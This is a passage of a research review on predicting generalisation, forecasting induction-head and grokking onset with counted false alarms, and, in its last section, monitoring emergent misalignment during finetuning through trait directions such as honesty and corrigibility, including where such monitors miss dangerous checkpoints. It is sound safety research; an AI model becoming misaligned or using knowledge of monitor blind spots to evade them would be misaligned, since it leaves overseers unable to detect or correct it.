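Suppose measure A ranks 75% of pairs correctly, whether the batch size, learning rate, weight decay or depth changes. Its correlation is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for each setting, so its average is 0.5. Measure B ranks every pair correctly when any of the first three settings changes, and every pair wrongly when the depth changes. Its correlations are 1, 1, 1 and −1, which also average 0.5, but B is worse than chance for choosing between networks of different depths.

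One of the measures in the 2019 study behaved much like B. It divides each layer's sum of squared weights by the square of the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input, then adds up the results. Its average correlation was 0.24, but its correlation for depth was −0.90. Every extra layer adds a positive term to the sum, while the deeper networks generally had smaller gaps.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, therefore judged each measure by its worst result. They define an environment as two configurations that differ in one setting, such as the same network with two blocks of layers and with three. They trained ten seeds of each configuration, which gives 100 pairs per environment. The sign error is the share of pairs that the measure ranks wrongly, so 0 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every pair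 is ranked wrongly. A measure's final score is its highest sign error in any environment. A measure that is right 75% of the time in every environment scores 0.25, while one that is always wrong in at least one environment scores 1.

The team tested 24 measures on about 10,000 networks, varying the learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training set size. Every measure had at least one environment with a sign error of 1, meaning it ranked every pair wrongly. With ten seeds on each side, a measure unrelated to the gap would rank all 100 pairs wrongly in about one in 185,000 environments. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain these errors, except perhaps in environments where few pairs remained after the team removed those whose gaps were too close to tell apart.

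The worst of thousands of environments is a severe standard. Like a limit on the family-wise error rate, it becomes harder to meet as the number of tests grows, and it treats a measure that fails once the same as one that fails nearly everywhere. Dziugaite and colleagues treat it as a starting point for finding out where each measure fails:

- Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set. Some based on sums of squared weights did not, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
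- For depth, many measures failed in most environments. A magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes measure did well when networks grew from three blocks to four but failed completely from four to five.
- For width, only 328 of 4,000 environments were usable, because width hardly affected the gap.

The two studies' results on depth also conflict. On CIFAR-10, no measure in the 2020 study did much better than guessing on average, whereas several in the 2019 study had correlations above 0.8. Most of the 2019 networks used dropout and none of the 2020 networks did, which may be part of the reason. The results differed even though both teams used similar networks and the same images, so a good result in one set of experiments is weak evidence that a measure will do well in another.

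### Small training changes that reverse a measure

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many of these measures are fragile: a change in training that barely affects test error can greatly alter a measure or reverse its trend. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on between 100 and 50,000 clothing images from FashionMNIST. With gradient descent plus momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, the path norm was near 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. When they lowered Adam's learning rate to 0.001, the path norm was again between 100,000 and 1,000,000 before falling by four orders of magnitude. This tenfold reduction also reversed how the path norm responded to wrong labels in the training data.

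The test error hardly changed when the learning rate changed tenfold, so a measure of generalisation should not have changed much either, even though a tenfold change in learning rate is not obviously small.

The PAC-Bayes measure is less sensitive to such changes, but it gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, even though the test errors were far apart. Its response to wrong labels depended on the optimiser. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, it rose from about 3.6 to over 4.7 as the share of wrong labels increased, while with momentum it stayed at about 12 to 13. A threshold of 6 would therefore separate the two optimisers but not detect the wrong labels.

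The experiment most relevant to monitoring follows single runs past the point of perfect training accuracy. With momentum, the path norm declined slowly after that point. With Adam, it rose from about 0.01 to about 1 over the run and was still rising after perfect training accuracy, while the test error stayed on a similar scale. The overall weight norm and the PAC-Bayes measure also kept growing under Adam. An alarm for a rise in any of these measures would probably have fired when nothing important was happening. The inverse margin was steadier and settled near a low value with both optimisers.

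Zhang and Louis also prove that the size of a network's weights can change without affecting its predictions. In networks with certain normalisation layers, multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves every prediction unchanged. They construct a training schedule, with an exponentially growing learning rate and adjusted weight decay, whose weights at step *t* are exactly α^(−t) times those of an ordinary run, where α is slightly below 1. With α = 0.9999, the weights are about 150 times larger after 50,000 steps, but the two networks make identical predictions at every step. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights will differ between them.

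As an alternative, they recommend a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data. The bound ranked the three datasets correctly, but it doesn't use the trained weights, so it has the same value throughout a run and can't serve as an alarm. Stability alone isn't enough either, since the number of weights in the network has a perfect score on their stability index and also never changes during training.

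### A competition with held-out tasks

There are dozens of measures and many possible versions of each, so researchers can easily tune a measure to the networks used to test it. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a benchmark designed to prevent this, Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning. Entrants submitted a program that takes a trained network and its training data and returns one number, which should be higher for networks with larger generalization gaps.

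The organisers divided the networks into eight tasks. Entrants could download two, which used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, to develop their programs. Two more, which used another set of photographs, determined the scores on a public leaderboard. Only the last four decided the winners. These used images of flowers, pets, and clothing, and CIFAR-10 with randomly altered images. According to the competition's website, CodaLab's *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020), development began on 14 July 2020 and the final phase lasted from 22 October to 1 November, so entrants had little time to tune their programs to the final tasks.

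Mežnar and Škrlj (2020), in *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning*, built the eighth-place entry by automatically searching for the combination of simple measures that worked best on the provided networks. Such a search will always find a combination that seems to work on those networks.

The held-out tasks used different images but the same general type of network. All eight tasks used convolutional image classifiers without skip connections (links that let information bypass layers), so success would be weak evidence about language models. The scoring rule measured how much a program's ranking of two networks reduced the uncertainty about which had the larger gap, after accounting for known training settings. It ignored direction, so a program that was always wrong would have scored as well as one that was always right. That is acceptable in a search for informative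 quantities, but anyone using a quantity as an alarm needs to know in advance whether a high or low value signals a problem.

### Measures that work within a fixed setting

Defenders of complexity measures can reply that a measure need not work for every network. Dziugaite and colleagues make part of this case themselves with the support vector machine, an older method that separates two classes with a flat boundary. It chooses the smallest weights that keep every training example at a set margin, and the size of those weights gives a valid bound on the error. Multiplying the weights by ten after training would leave every prediction unchanged but make the bound much worse. The size of the weights is informative only because of how the method chose them, so requiring a measure to work under every intervention would exclude it.

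The data also contain some successes. On SVHN alone, some measures were reliable in about 90% of environments. In a separate test, many measures predicted the numerical size of the gap better than a constant guess did in every configuration. PAC-Bayes measures based on flatness and measures based on the path norm were among the best.

Zhang and Louis discuss another reply, that a measure should respond to the optimiser because the optimiser affects what the network learns. They accept this when the predictions change, but object to measures that move by orders of magnitude when the predictions and test error stay almost the same. Defenders also point to versions that correct for the size of the weights. Zhang and Louis say they tested such versions and still found reversals.

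Complexity measures that work only within a fixed setting are more useful for monitoring than for finding a general theory. The architecture and optimiser usually stay the same throughout a run, so a measure that fails when depth changes may still be useful. But the learning rate often changes during training, and the path norm drifted under Adam even when every setting was constant. A team would need to set its threshold using runs with the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule, including stretches of training in which nothing important happens.

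## Forecasting when induction heads form, with false alarms counted

Howe deliberately trained runs that seemed to be approaching an event that never came, first for grokking and then for induction heads, and counted how often each signal raised a false alarm in them. Such runs are a much harder test for an alarm than a stretch of training in which nothing important happens.

Under the scoring rules, a signal may raise only one alarm per run, and an alarm after the event earns no lead time. Howe chooses every threshold on training runs and accepts an alarm rule only if it fires in at most 5% of negative runs. Each set of runs must contain at least five negative ones. Howe adopted this minimum after fitting a rule with a single negative run and getting a meaningless result.

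Negative runs are not all equally informative. Some ended too early and might have reached the event with more training, so an alarm in them may be correct. Others learned the wrong structure. Howe also built some negative runs on purpose, altering the data or the network so that the event could not happen.

### Grokking when the training recipe changes

The grokking half of the study uses 466 runs on either modular arithmetic or the handwritten digits of MNIST. Many came from Howe's earlier experiments, which had changed the time to generalisation by a factor of up to about 100.

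Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, trained models on addition modulo 97 with a second loss that pulls together the internal representations of examples in the same group. When each group contained the pairs (a, b) with the same sum, 22 of 30 runs generalised within 50,000 steps. With groups based on the difference a − b, which a model can represent using the same waves as the sum, 14 of 15 did. With random groups, none of 20 did.

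Another kind of experiment holds the weight norm at a fixed value. Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, found that raising this value by 10 made ordinary training at least 31 times slower to generalise, but training with the second loss only 1.22 times slower.

These interventions break the usual link between the weight norm and generalisation, so they test whether a signal still works when the training recipe changes. On new runs with a familiar recipe, the best rule was a multivariate forecaster, which combines several signals. Its median lead was 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before generalisation, and it raised no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. But when Howe tuned the signals only on ordinary runs and tested them on runs with an intervention, the weight norm had a median lead of zero and the multivariate forecaster also failed.

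The inputs that had kept the forecaster's false alarms low also made it fail. Suppose ordinary runs generalise only after the norm drops below 50. A rule that waits for this drop will avoid many false alarms. But if an experimenter holds the norm at 60 and the model generalises anyway because of the second loss, the rule never fires.

A simpler signal, the content probe, still gave median leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps under the changed recipes. It measures whether the structure needed for the task is forming in the model's representations, for example by checking whether examples with the same answer have more similar representations than examples with different answers. However, it doesn't take the norm into account, which makes it more prone to false alarms. Howe's compromise is an alarm that requires both a high probe reading and a norm within a range taken from the earlier experiments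 rather than fitted to the new runs. This rule missed no events under the changed recipe and had a median lead of 12,400 steps, or 53% of the delay.

The compromise has worked only on MNIST. On modular arithmetic, no rule met the 5% limit, because the blocked runs showed more apparent progress than the successful runs did before they generalised. Thresholds fitted on either task also failed on the other. These results qualify the first earlier study's claim that, in all 51 runs that generalised, at least one of two probe readings passed a threshold beforehand. The claim does not cover how many of the other 44 runs passed the same thresholds.

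The spectral probe that failed its pre-registered confirmation had the longest apparent lead, 34,200 steps. It needs no labels, which would make it easy to apply to other tasks. But it raised false alarms in new runs that had learned the wrong structure. Howe examined individual runs and found that the probe had mostly detected the intervention. Other grokking signals may similarly have reflected the weight decay setting.

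### How a previous-token head feeds an induction head

For language models, Howe used a measure derived from the mechanism, the strength of the previous-token head that an induction head depends on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, trace this dependence to the query and key vectors that produce the attention logits. For an induction head to continue A B C A B with C, the query vector *q* from the second B has to match the key vector *k* at C, but that key alone describes only C. The previous-token head adds information about the first B to the key, so the query can match it.

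The heads within a layer all read the same input, so an induction head can't use what another head in its own layer is writing. This is why ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads. In the experiment that built the previous-token head's contribution into the attention calculation, Olsson and colleagues mixed each token's key with the key of the token before it:

k_j → s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_{j−1}

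where *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. With this change, even one-layer models showed the sharp improvement in in-context learning.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the circuit into five steps. The previous-token head has to attend to the previous token and copy its content. The induction head has to read the right information, match the query to the key, and copy the result to the output. A previous-token score measures only the first step, so a high score doesn't show that the rest of the circuit is forming.

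An observer also can't know in advance which head to watch. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) started three training runs from the same random network but varied the initial token embeddings, the order of the data and the tokenizer. Out of 144 heads, the three models had no previous-token head or induction head in common. A monitor therefore has to score all the heads in the early layers and use the highest score.

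### One predicted date for every seed

Anyone can estimate when induction heads will form before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the formula

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where U is the number of training steps, B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in a sequence. Doubling the batch size, for example, brings the change forward by about 23% in steps, although the model will have seen more tokens by then. The number of weights made no significant difference. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, the correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986.

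The formula has no term for the seed, so it predicts that induction heads will form at the same point in every run with the same settings. Aoyama and colleagues checked six settings with three seeds each and found little variation between seeds. An internal signal can improve on the formula only by predicting that variation.

Seeds matter much more for some related abilities. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) tested public Pythia models on completing a repeated string of numbers. Models that differed only in their seed learned this at widely different points in training, and some never did. In one case, inserting the attention patterns of two heads from after the change into the model from before it recovered most of the improvement.

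### Thirty seeds with the same settings

To measure the variation between seeds, Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language. In this language, the current token determines the probabilities for the next one, and some passages repeat earlier text. The distance between repetitions varies, so a model can't predict them by always looking back the same number of tokens. Thirty of the models had two layers and differed only in their seed. The other 15 were designed as negative runs. Ten of them used the same language without repetition, so learning induction wouldn't have improved their predictions, and five had only one layer.

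The event to forecast was an improvement of at least 2 nats in predicting repeated random tokens, in two consecutive evaluations. A 2-nat improvement means giving the correct token about 7.4 times as much probability. The alarm fired when the previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10.

The precursor's alarms came in almost the same order as the events (rank correlation 0.977), with a median lead of 975 steps, about 15% of the time to the event. With the best threshold, chosen after seeing all the results, the training loss had the same correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run its alarm came 25 steps after the event. Howe had planned to compare the two signals by rank correlation alone, which showed no advantage for the precursor. The study reports this as a failed prediction and now gives both correlation and lead. Early gains on the copying test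 itself were uncorrelated with the timing of the event (−0.03).

All 30 events came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so someone who had seen earlier runs with these settings could have predicted a 1,750-step range before training began. The precursor narrowed this range to 300 steps. To set the width, Howe used 15 of the seeds to measure the errors of a simple forecast, the alarm time plus 975 steps. With 15 errors and a target of 90% coverage, the standard method, split conformal prediction, uses the largest error as the margin on each side, here about 150 steps. The event fell within the predicted interval in all 15 remaining runs.

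The negative runs caused no false alarms. In the ten without repetition, the previous-token score never exceeded 0.061, although Howe had expected the precursor to form in them. In this language, the current token provides all the information needed to predict the next one, so attending to the previous token helps only with copying. These runs were therefore an easy test for the precursor.

### Blind tests and a language built to defeat the precursor

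Howe then fixed the forecasting rule, recorded it in a public code repository, and scored it once on new runs with different settings. In the first blind test, the models were wider and the text was less repetitive. The second used a new language with different token probabilities. Both tests went well, even though Howe had named the fixed offset as the part most likely to fail.

To try to make the rule fail, Howe next built a "trap language" in which the probabilities for the next token also depend on the previous token, so a previous-token head is useful even if the model never learns to copy. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which induction could not form, with the precursor passing its threshold between steps 650 and 4,400.

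Howe eliminated false alarms in the ten blocked runs with a combined rule, specified before seeing the results. The rule fires only if the previous-token score and an early improvement in copying both pass their thresholds at the same evaluation. The early copying signal alone had given temporary false alarms in two of ten runs. In the ten trap-language runs that did learn induction, the combined rule ranked the events perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

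| Test | Events inside the forecast interval | Median lead (steps) | False alarms in negative runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 15 of 15 | 975 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition (blind) | 10 of 10 | 1,012 | 0 of 3 |
| New token probabilities (blind) | 9 of 10 | 988 | 0 of 3 |
| Trap language, precursor alone | not given | not given | 10 of 10 |
| Trap language, combined rule | not given | 1,900 | 0 of 10 |

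In the trap language, the timing of the combined alarm may depend mostly on the copying test. Across all of Howe's runs, alarms came between 74% and 90% of the way to the event. A lead of 1,900 steps therefore puts the combined alarm at about step 5,400 or later, by which time the precursor had passed its threshold in every blocked run. If the precursor formed equally early in the runs that learned induction, the first improvement in copying determined when the alarm came. The rule would then be close to a sensitive behavioural test, with the precursor filtering out false alarms. That would be a surprising reversal, because early gains in copying were unrelated to timing in the original language.

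### From a fixed offset to a ratio

The 975-step offset between alarm and event held in two blind tests, but it changed with the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A gap of about 2,200 steps is far outside the forecast interval of 825 to 1,125.

Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found a more stable pattern. The alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to the event, so the event came at about 1.19 times the alarm step. In half of the runs, the alarm came between 82.5% and 86.5% of the way to the event, although the time to the event varied threefold. Howe then registered a forecast that the event would come between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step, and tested it on five new runs at a learning rate not used before. All five events fell within that range, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step.

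The ratio works for more settings than the fixed offset, but it is much less precise. If the alarm comes at step 5,550, the forecast range is about 6,160 to 7,550, or 1,400 steps. At the original settings, that is hardly better than the 1,750-step range earlier seeds would have provided before training. The ratio is therefore most useful when a developer changes the training recipe and has no earlier formation times to rely on.

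Nobody knows why the ratio is about 1.19. A lower learning rate may stretch every stage of learning by a similar amount, which would keep the ratio stable but wouldn't explain its value. Howe hypothesizes that the circuit competes with other learnable patterns for influence over the weights.

### The order of events in public models

Howe also looked for the precursor in models trained by others. In five Pythia models, the previous-token head formed before the induction head. In one example, after 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score was 0.37, while the induction score was 0.019 and the model's advantage on repeated text was 0.022 nats. At the next public checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score was 0.93 and the advantage was 9.7 nats. The precursor gave an earlier alarm than the best loss threshold in four of the five models.

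All five models changed at the same checkpoint, as expected if the settings determine when the change happens. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens, for Pythia's settings. The change actually happened a little later, between steps 512 and 1,000.

*PolyPythias* has ten runs at each model size it covers, but they have no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, when induction heads form, so they can't show which seed formed them first. Howe also argues that public models can't be used to test forecasts for individual seeds, but the reason given, that each configuration has only one run, isn't quite right.

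The same order appeared in two generations of OLMo, open models from the Allen Institute for AI, with thresholds Howe had fixed beforehand. The first OLMo model had a previous-token score of 0.43 after 8 billion tokens but did not pass the copying threshold until the checkpoint at 12 billion. In OLMo 2, the precursor was present after 1 billion tokens, when the model had no copying ability. The next checkpoint Howe tested, at 21 billion tokens, had passed the copying threshold. Howe's measurements suggest that OLMo's first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, is early enough for studying this change, although Aoyama and colleagues had ruled OLMo out because they expected that checkpoint to be too late.

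These results are good evidence that the precursor appears before induction heads in real language models. They don't provide a false alarm rate, however, because all of these models went on to form induction heads. Models can also lose the ability later. In the smallest Pythia model, the induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, and a monitor that stops once induction heads form would miss this drop.

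### What no false alarms in 33 runs can prove

Across all the language-model experiments, the combined rule gave no false alarms in 33 purpose-built negative runs. Howe describes the rule as "certified", but its true false alarm rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is π and the runs are independent, the chance of no false alarm in *n* runs is (1 − π)^n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use this to work out how common a side effect could be when no patient in a small trial has had it. Setting the chance to 5% gives the highest rate compatible with the data at 95% confidence:

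π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Negative runs, none with a false alarm | Highest compatible false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 8.7% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A false-alarm rate of 8.7% would be a serious problem for a rare event. If one run in 100 developed the ability, and the alarm never missed it, only about 10% of alarms would be correct.

Even 8.7% may be too optimistic, because it is calculated as if the 33 runs were a sample from a single population. The precursor alone never gave a false alarm in the original language and always gave one in the trap language, so its overall rate depends entirely on how many runs of each kind Howe trained. The ten blocked runs of the trap language were the hardest test of the combined rule, so their limit of 26% is more relevant. Ten correct forecast intervals out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, and five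 out of five with a rate as low as 55%.

This problem is common in AI evaluation. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) applies one-sided tests to claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. It finds that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power to support the policy claims made alongside them. It also proposes a sequential test, which checks results as they arrive and needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. A similar design could reduce the negative runs needed to test an alarm.

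### From small models to a frontier run

Howe's forecasts concern one ability, induction, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. Tests on the public models, which have at most about a billion weights, confirm only the order of events. Howe is the sole author, and the registrations are dated commits in Howe's own public repository that no third party has confirmed. The paper lists many failed predictions, which makes selective reporting seem less likely, but an independent replication would be better evidence. It would take little computing power, since Howe trained all the models on a single consumer graphics card.

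Applying the method to a frontier model is much harder because a developer usually trains such a model once and has no matching run in which the ability being studied can't form. Howe proposes building a library of such runs by removing the data that teaches an ability or by changing the architecture, and argues that this is possible in principle at any scale. Researchers know enough about induction to do this well. Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the word-pair statistics of real web pages and controlled how reliably a repeated token was followed by the same token as before. When this happened only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often tokens were repeated. Such runs would be a more realistic test than Howe's repetition-free text because the model would still see many repeated tokens.

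For most abilities that concern developers, nobody knows the precursor or which data to remove. Even if developers knew both, they would need 59 blocked runs with no false alarms to show that an alarm's false alarm rate is below 5%, and that is far too many runs at frontier scale. They would have to estimate the rate on smaller models trained with a different recipe, and Howe's grokking results show that an alarm tuned on one recipe can easily fail on another.

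## Detecting emergent misalignment during finetuning from chosen activation directions

Researchers know of no component like the previous-token head that has to form before emergent misalignment appears. They can still choose signals in advance by finding directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as honesty, then measuring whether finetuning shifts the activations along them. Nghiem and colleagues tested such a monitor in June 2026 and compared it with signals derived from the finetuning data.

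### From contrasting prompts to seven numbers

Each trait's direction is the difference between two averages of the original model's activations. To get the 150 prompts on each side, the team paired five system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation) with the same 30 questions. They recorded the activations at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything. If h⁺ is the average for the prompts that embody the trait and h⁻ the average for those that contradict it, the direction is

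d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

Dividing by the length makes every direction one unit long. If h_k is the average for the 115 neutral prompts at checkpoint *k*, the drift along the trait is

Δs_k = h_k · d − h_0 · d

where h_0 is the same average for the original model, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Real activation vectors have about 4,000 entries, but three are enough for an example. Suppose h⁺ = (3, 1, 2) and h⁻ = (0, 1, 6) for harmlessness. The difference is (3, 0, −4), which has length 5, so d = (0.6, 0, −0.8). If the original model's average is (8, 4, 8), its score is 4.8 − 6.4 = −1.6. If a later checkpoint's average is (6, 9, 9), its score is 3.6 − 7.2 = −3.6. The drift is −2, a move away from harmlessness. The largest change in the average was in the second entry, from 4 to 9, but it doesn't affect the score because the second entry of d is 0. A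 signal that measured only how far the average moved would mostly reflect that irrelevant change.

Repeating this for seven traits gives a drift vector of seven numbers. The team divides this vector by the length of h_0 because typical activation size differs about 80-fold between models.

Three of the traits (honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness) are standard aims for AI assistants. The other four (power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility, which means accepting correction) are common subjects of safety research. All seven directions come from the original model, so the finetuning results can't influence them, and they stay the same at every checkpoint. The team also used only the original model to choose which layer to read. They added each direction to the model's activations and measured how much its answers changed.

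The technique resembles persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025) and used to monitor, predict and reduce changes in a model's character during finetuning. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method automatically extracts a trait's direction using only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The method also takes a difference between two averages, but computes them from the model's generated answers. Nghiem and colleagues extend the idea from single traits to a fixed set of axes and test an alarm at each checkpoint.

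### The test on held-out data

The team finetuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Each run used 1,000 examples and produced 13 checkpoints, ten steps apart.

The team used four datasets for calibration: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly benign mixture with some harmful requests that the assistant obeys, and school mathematics. Training with three seeds for each model and dataset produced 48 runs and 624 checkpoints. For each model, the team fitted a regressor, a formula or program that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drifts. They then applied these regressors to 468 checkpoints from 36 runs on three held-out datasets: risky financial advice, subtle professional misinformation, and number sequences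 with sinister associations.

To measure the true rate of misaligned answers, the team asked the model 72 open-ended questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment. They excluded refusals, code and incoherent text, then counted answers that scored below 30 as misaligned. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of the remaining answers were misaligned, and the alarm fired if the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

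The paper's headline results all come from the random forest, one of its three regressors. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. The other two regressors are gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the previous ones, and ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs.

| Regressor | Dangerous checkpoints missed, of 217 | False alarms, of 251 safe checkpoints | AUROC |
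|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4 (1.8%) | 5 (2.0%) | 0.989 |
| Gradient boosting | 5 (2.3%) | 29 (11.6%) | 0.983 |
| Ridge | 36 (16.6%) | 53 (21.1%) | 0.936 |

The team preferred the random forest because it had the best AUROC in cross-validation on the calibration data. The choice matters, since Ridge raised ten times as many false alarms from the same seven numbers. Nearly half of these checkpoints were dangerous. If one in 100 were, only about a third of the random forest's alarms would be correct.

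The 468 checkpoints amount to far fewer than 468 independent tests, because all the dangerous ones came from 24 runs, about nine per run. Once a run becomes misaligned, it usually stays that way and its drift stays large, so the same correct call is counted about nine times. Nghiem and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole runs when they calculate confidence intervals. An earlier version of the paper, which set the threshold at 5%, reports intervals of 0.6% to 4.1% for missed checkpoints and 0.8% to 5.6% for false alarms. These intervals are probably still too narrow, because three runs that differ only in their seed are not fully independent, and there were only 12 combinations of model and dataset.

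The held-out datasets also resemble part of the calibration data. Two of them contain bad professional advice, some of it medical, and the calibration data also included bad medical advice. In a harder test on the calibration data, the team left out one dataset at a time and predicted it from the other three, and the AUROC was only 0.824. When the left-out dataset was bad medical advice, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. A random forest can't predict a rate higher than any in its calibration data, which may explain part of the failure. This test is a better indication than the headline figures of how the monitor would perform on a new kind of harmful data.

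### How early the alarm fires

The alarm fired at or before the behavioural crossing in 20 of the 24 dangerous runs, mostly at the same checkpoint. In the earlier version, where the count was 19, it fired before the crossing in six runs, at the same checkpoint in 13 and afterwards in five. The average lead was 0.8 steps and the median was zero, so the alarm detected the crossing but gave little or no advance warning of it.

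The time of the crossing is uncertain. If all 72 answers are usable, a checkpoint counts as dangerous when at least five are misaligned. A model with a true misalignment rate of 4% would give five or more misaligned answers about 16% of the time, so a lead or delay of one checkpoint may be noise in the behavioural test.

An alarm that was always on would also fire at or before every crossing, so the result has to be interpreted alongside the negative runs. The 12 runs on number sequences never became dangerous, although the dataset was designed to cause misalignment. None of these runs set off the alarm in the earlier version. Even if the runs are treated as independent, though they all used the same dataset, this is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 22% per run.

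All seven false alarms in that version came shortly before a crossing, in runs that became dangerous, so Nghiem and colleagues regard them as early warnings. That is reasonable if the question is whether a run will become dangerous. But the false alarm rate per checkpoint is also low in large part because 156 of the 245 safe checkpoints came from the number-sequence runs. Among the other 89, which came from runs that became dangerous, the rate was about 8%.

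### Chosen directions against data-driven ones

The team tested several other signals on the same task. Some were generic statistics, such as the training loss and the sizes of the drift in any direction and of the weight update. The "semantic" control used seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour, formality and verbosity, and the random control used seven arbitrary directions.

Two signals were data-driven. The first, adapted from Soligo and colleagues, used principal component analysis to find the seven directions along which activations varied most in the calibration runs. The second used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few features. The dominant trait axis was a hybrid, the single combination of the seven traits that varied most during calibration.

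The table uses the 5% threshold from the earlier version. After that version, the team added two baselines: the size of the weight update and a persona vector for "evil".

| Signal | Regressor | Missed, of 223 | False alarms, of 245 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 5 | 7 | 0.990 |
| Seven traits | Gradient boosting | 6 | 41 | 0.977 |
| Seven traits | Ridge | 41 | 56 | 0.927 |
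| Dominant trait axis | Random forest | 11 | 11 | 0.980 |
| Size of drift | Random forest | 44 | 4 | 0.960 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 102 | 37 | 0.765 |
| Seven principal components | Ridge | 41 | 6 | 0.954 |
| Seven principal components | Random forest | 88 | 2 | 0.812 |
| Seven principal components | Gradient boosting | 96 | 0 | 0.804 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Ridge | 69 | 52 | 0.864 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Random forest | 76 | 4 | 0.941 |
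| Sparse autoencoder | Gradient boosting | 80 | 6 | 0.912 |
| Seven semantic directions | Random forest | 73 | about 10 | not given |
| Seven random directions (average of ten draws) | Random forest | 83 | not given | not given |

With the best regressor for each signal, the chosen traits missed 2.2% of dangerous checkpoints and the principal components missed 18.4%, with almost the same number of false alarms. The semantic directions missed 33% and the random ones 37%, so tracking seven arbitrary numbers is not enough. The training loss missed 46%. For Llama on risky financial advice, ranking checkpoints by training loss was worse than guessing.

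The traits' advantage over the principal components came from one model, Qwen. The principal components missed 41 dangerous checkpoints, and 38 of those were all the dangerous checkpoints on Qwen. On the other three models, they missed three and the traits missed four. Both signals ranked the checkpoints perfectly within each combination of model and dataset that had dangerous checkpoints. The principal-component monitor for Qwen therefore had the right order but predicted rates that were too low, and a lower alarm threshold would have fixed the misses. This means the result doesn't show that the principal components lack the information needed to detect misalignment. Better calibration is still a real advantage of the traits, because a live monitor has to set its threshold before it sees the new run.

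The traits outperform the principal components only when the regressor can fit nonlinear relationships. With Ridge, which is linear, both signals missed 41 checkpoints, but the traits produced 56 false alarms and the principal components produced six.

The team didn't tune the baselines as much as its own monitor. It fitted a separate regressor for each signal and model, using the same calibration runs. But it chose the danger threshold (first 5%, later 6%) by testing its own monitor on the calibration data, then applied that threshold to the baselines. The layer was also the one where the trait directions strongly affected the model's answers. The sparse autoencoder was an especially weak baseline, with only 256 features and a few seconds of training on a small sample.

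*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a much larger effort from OpenAI, had a better result with data-driven features. It used sparse autoencoders to find a "toxic persona" feature that was active in every emergently misaligned model the researchers examined. Adding or removing the feature changed how misaligned the models were, and it sometimes indicated that a training procedure would cause misalignment before sampled answers did. The researchers found the feature retrospectively, by studying models that were already misaligned. Anyone testing the same model can now choose it in advance, so whether a signal counts as exploratory or chosen depends partly on when the test takes place.

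### How many traits the alarm needs

The monitor may not need all seven directions. At the 5% threshold, it missed as many checkpoints with only honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness as with all seven. When the team removed honesty as well, the share missed rose from 2.2% to 15.2%. In the revised version, the monitor missed six of 217 checkpoints (2.8%) with honesty alone and four with all seven traits.

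But the team would not have chosen honesty from the calibration data alone. The elimination procedure used only those data and kept helpfulness as the last trait, and helpfulness alone missed 17.9% of the held-out checkpoints. Recording all seven traits therefore protected against picking the wrong one.

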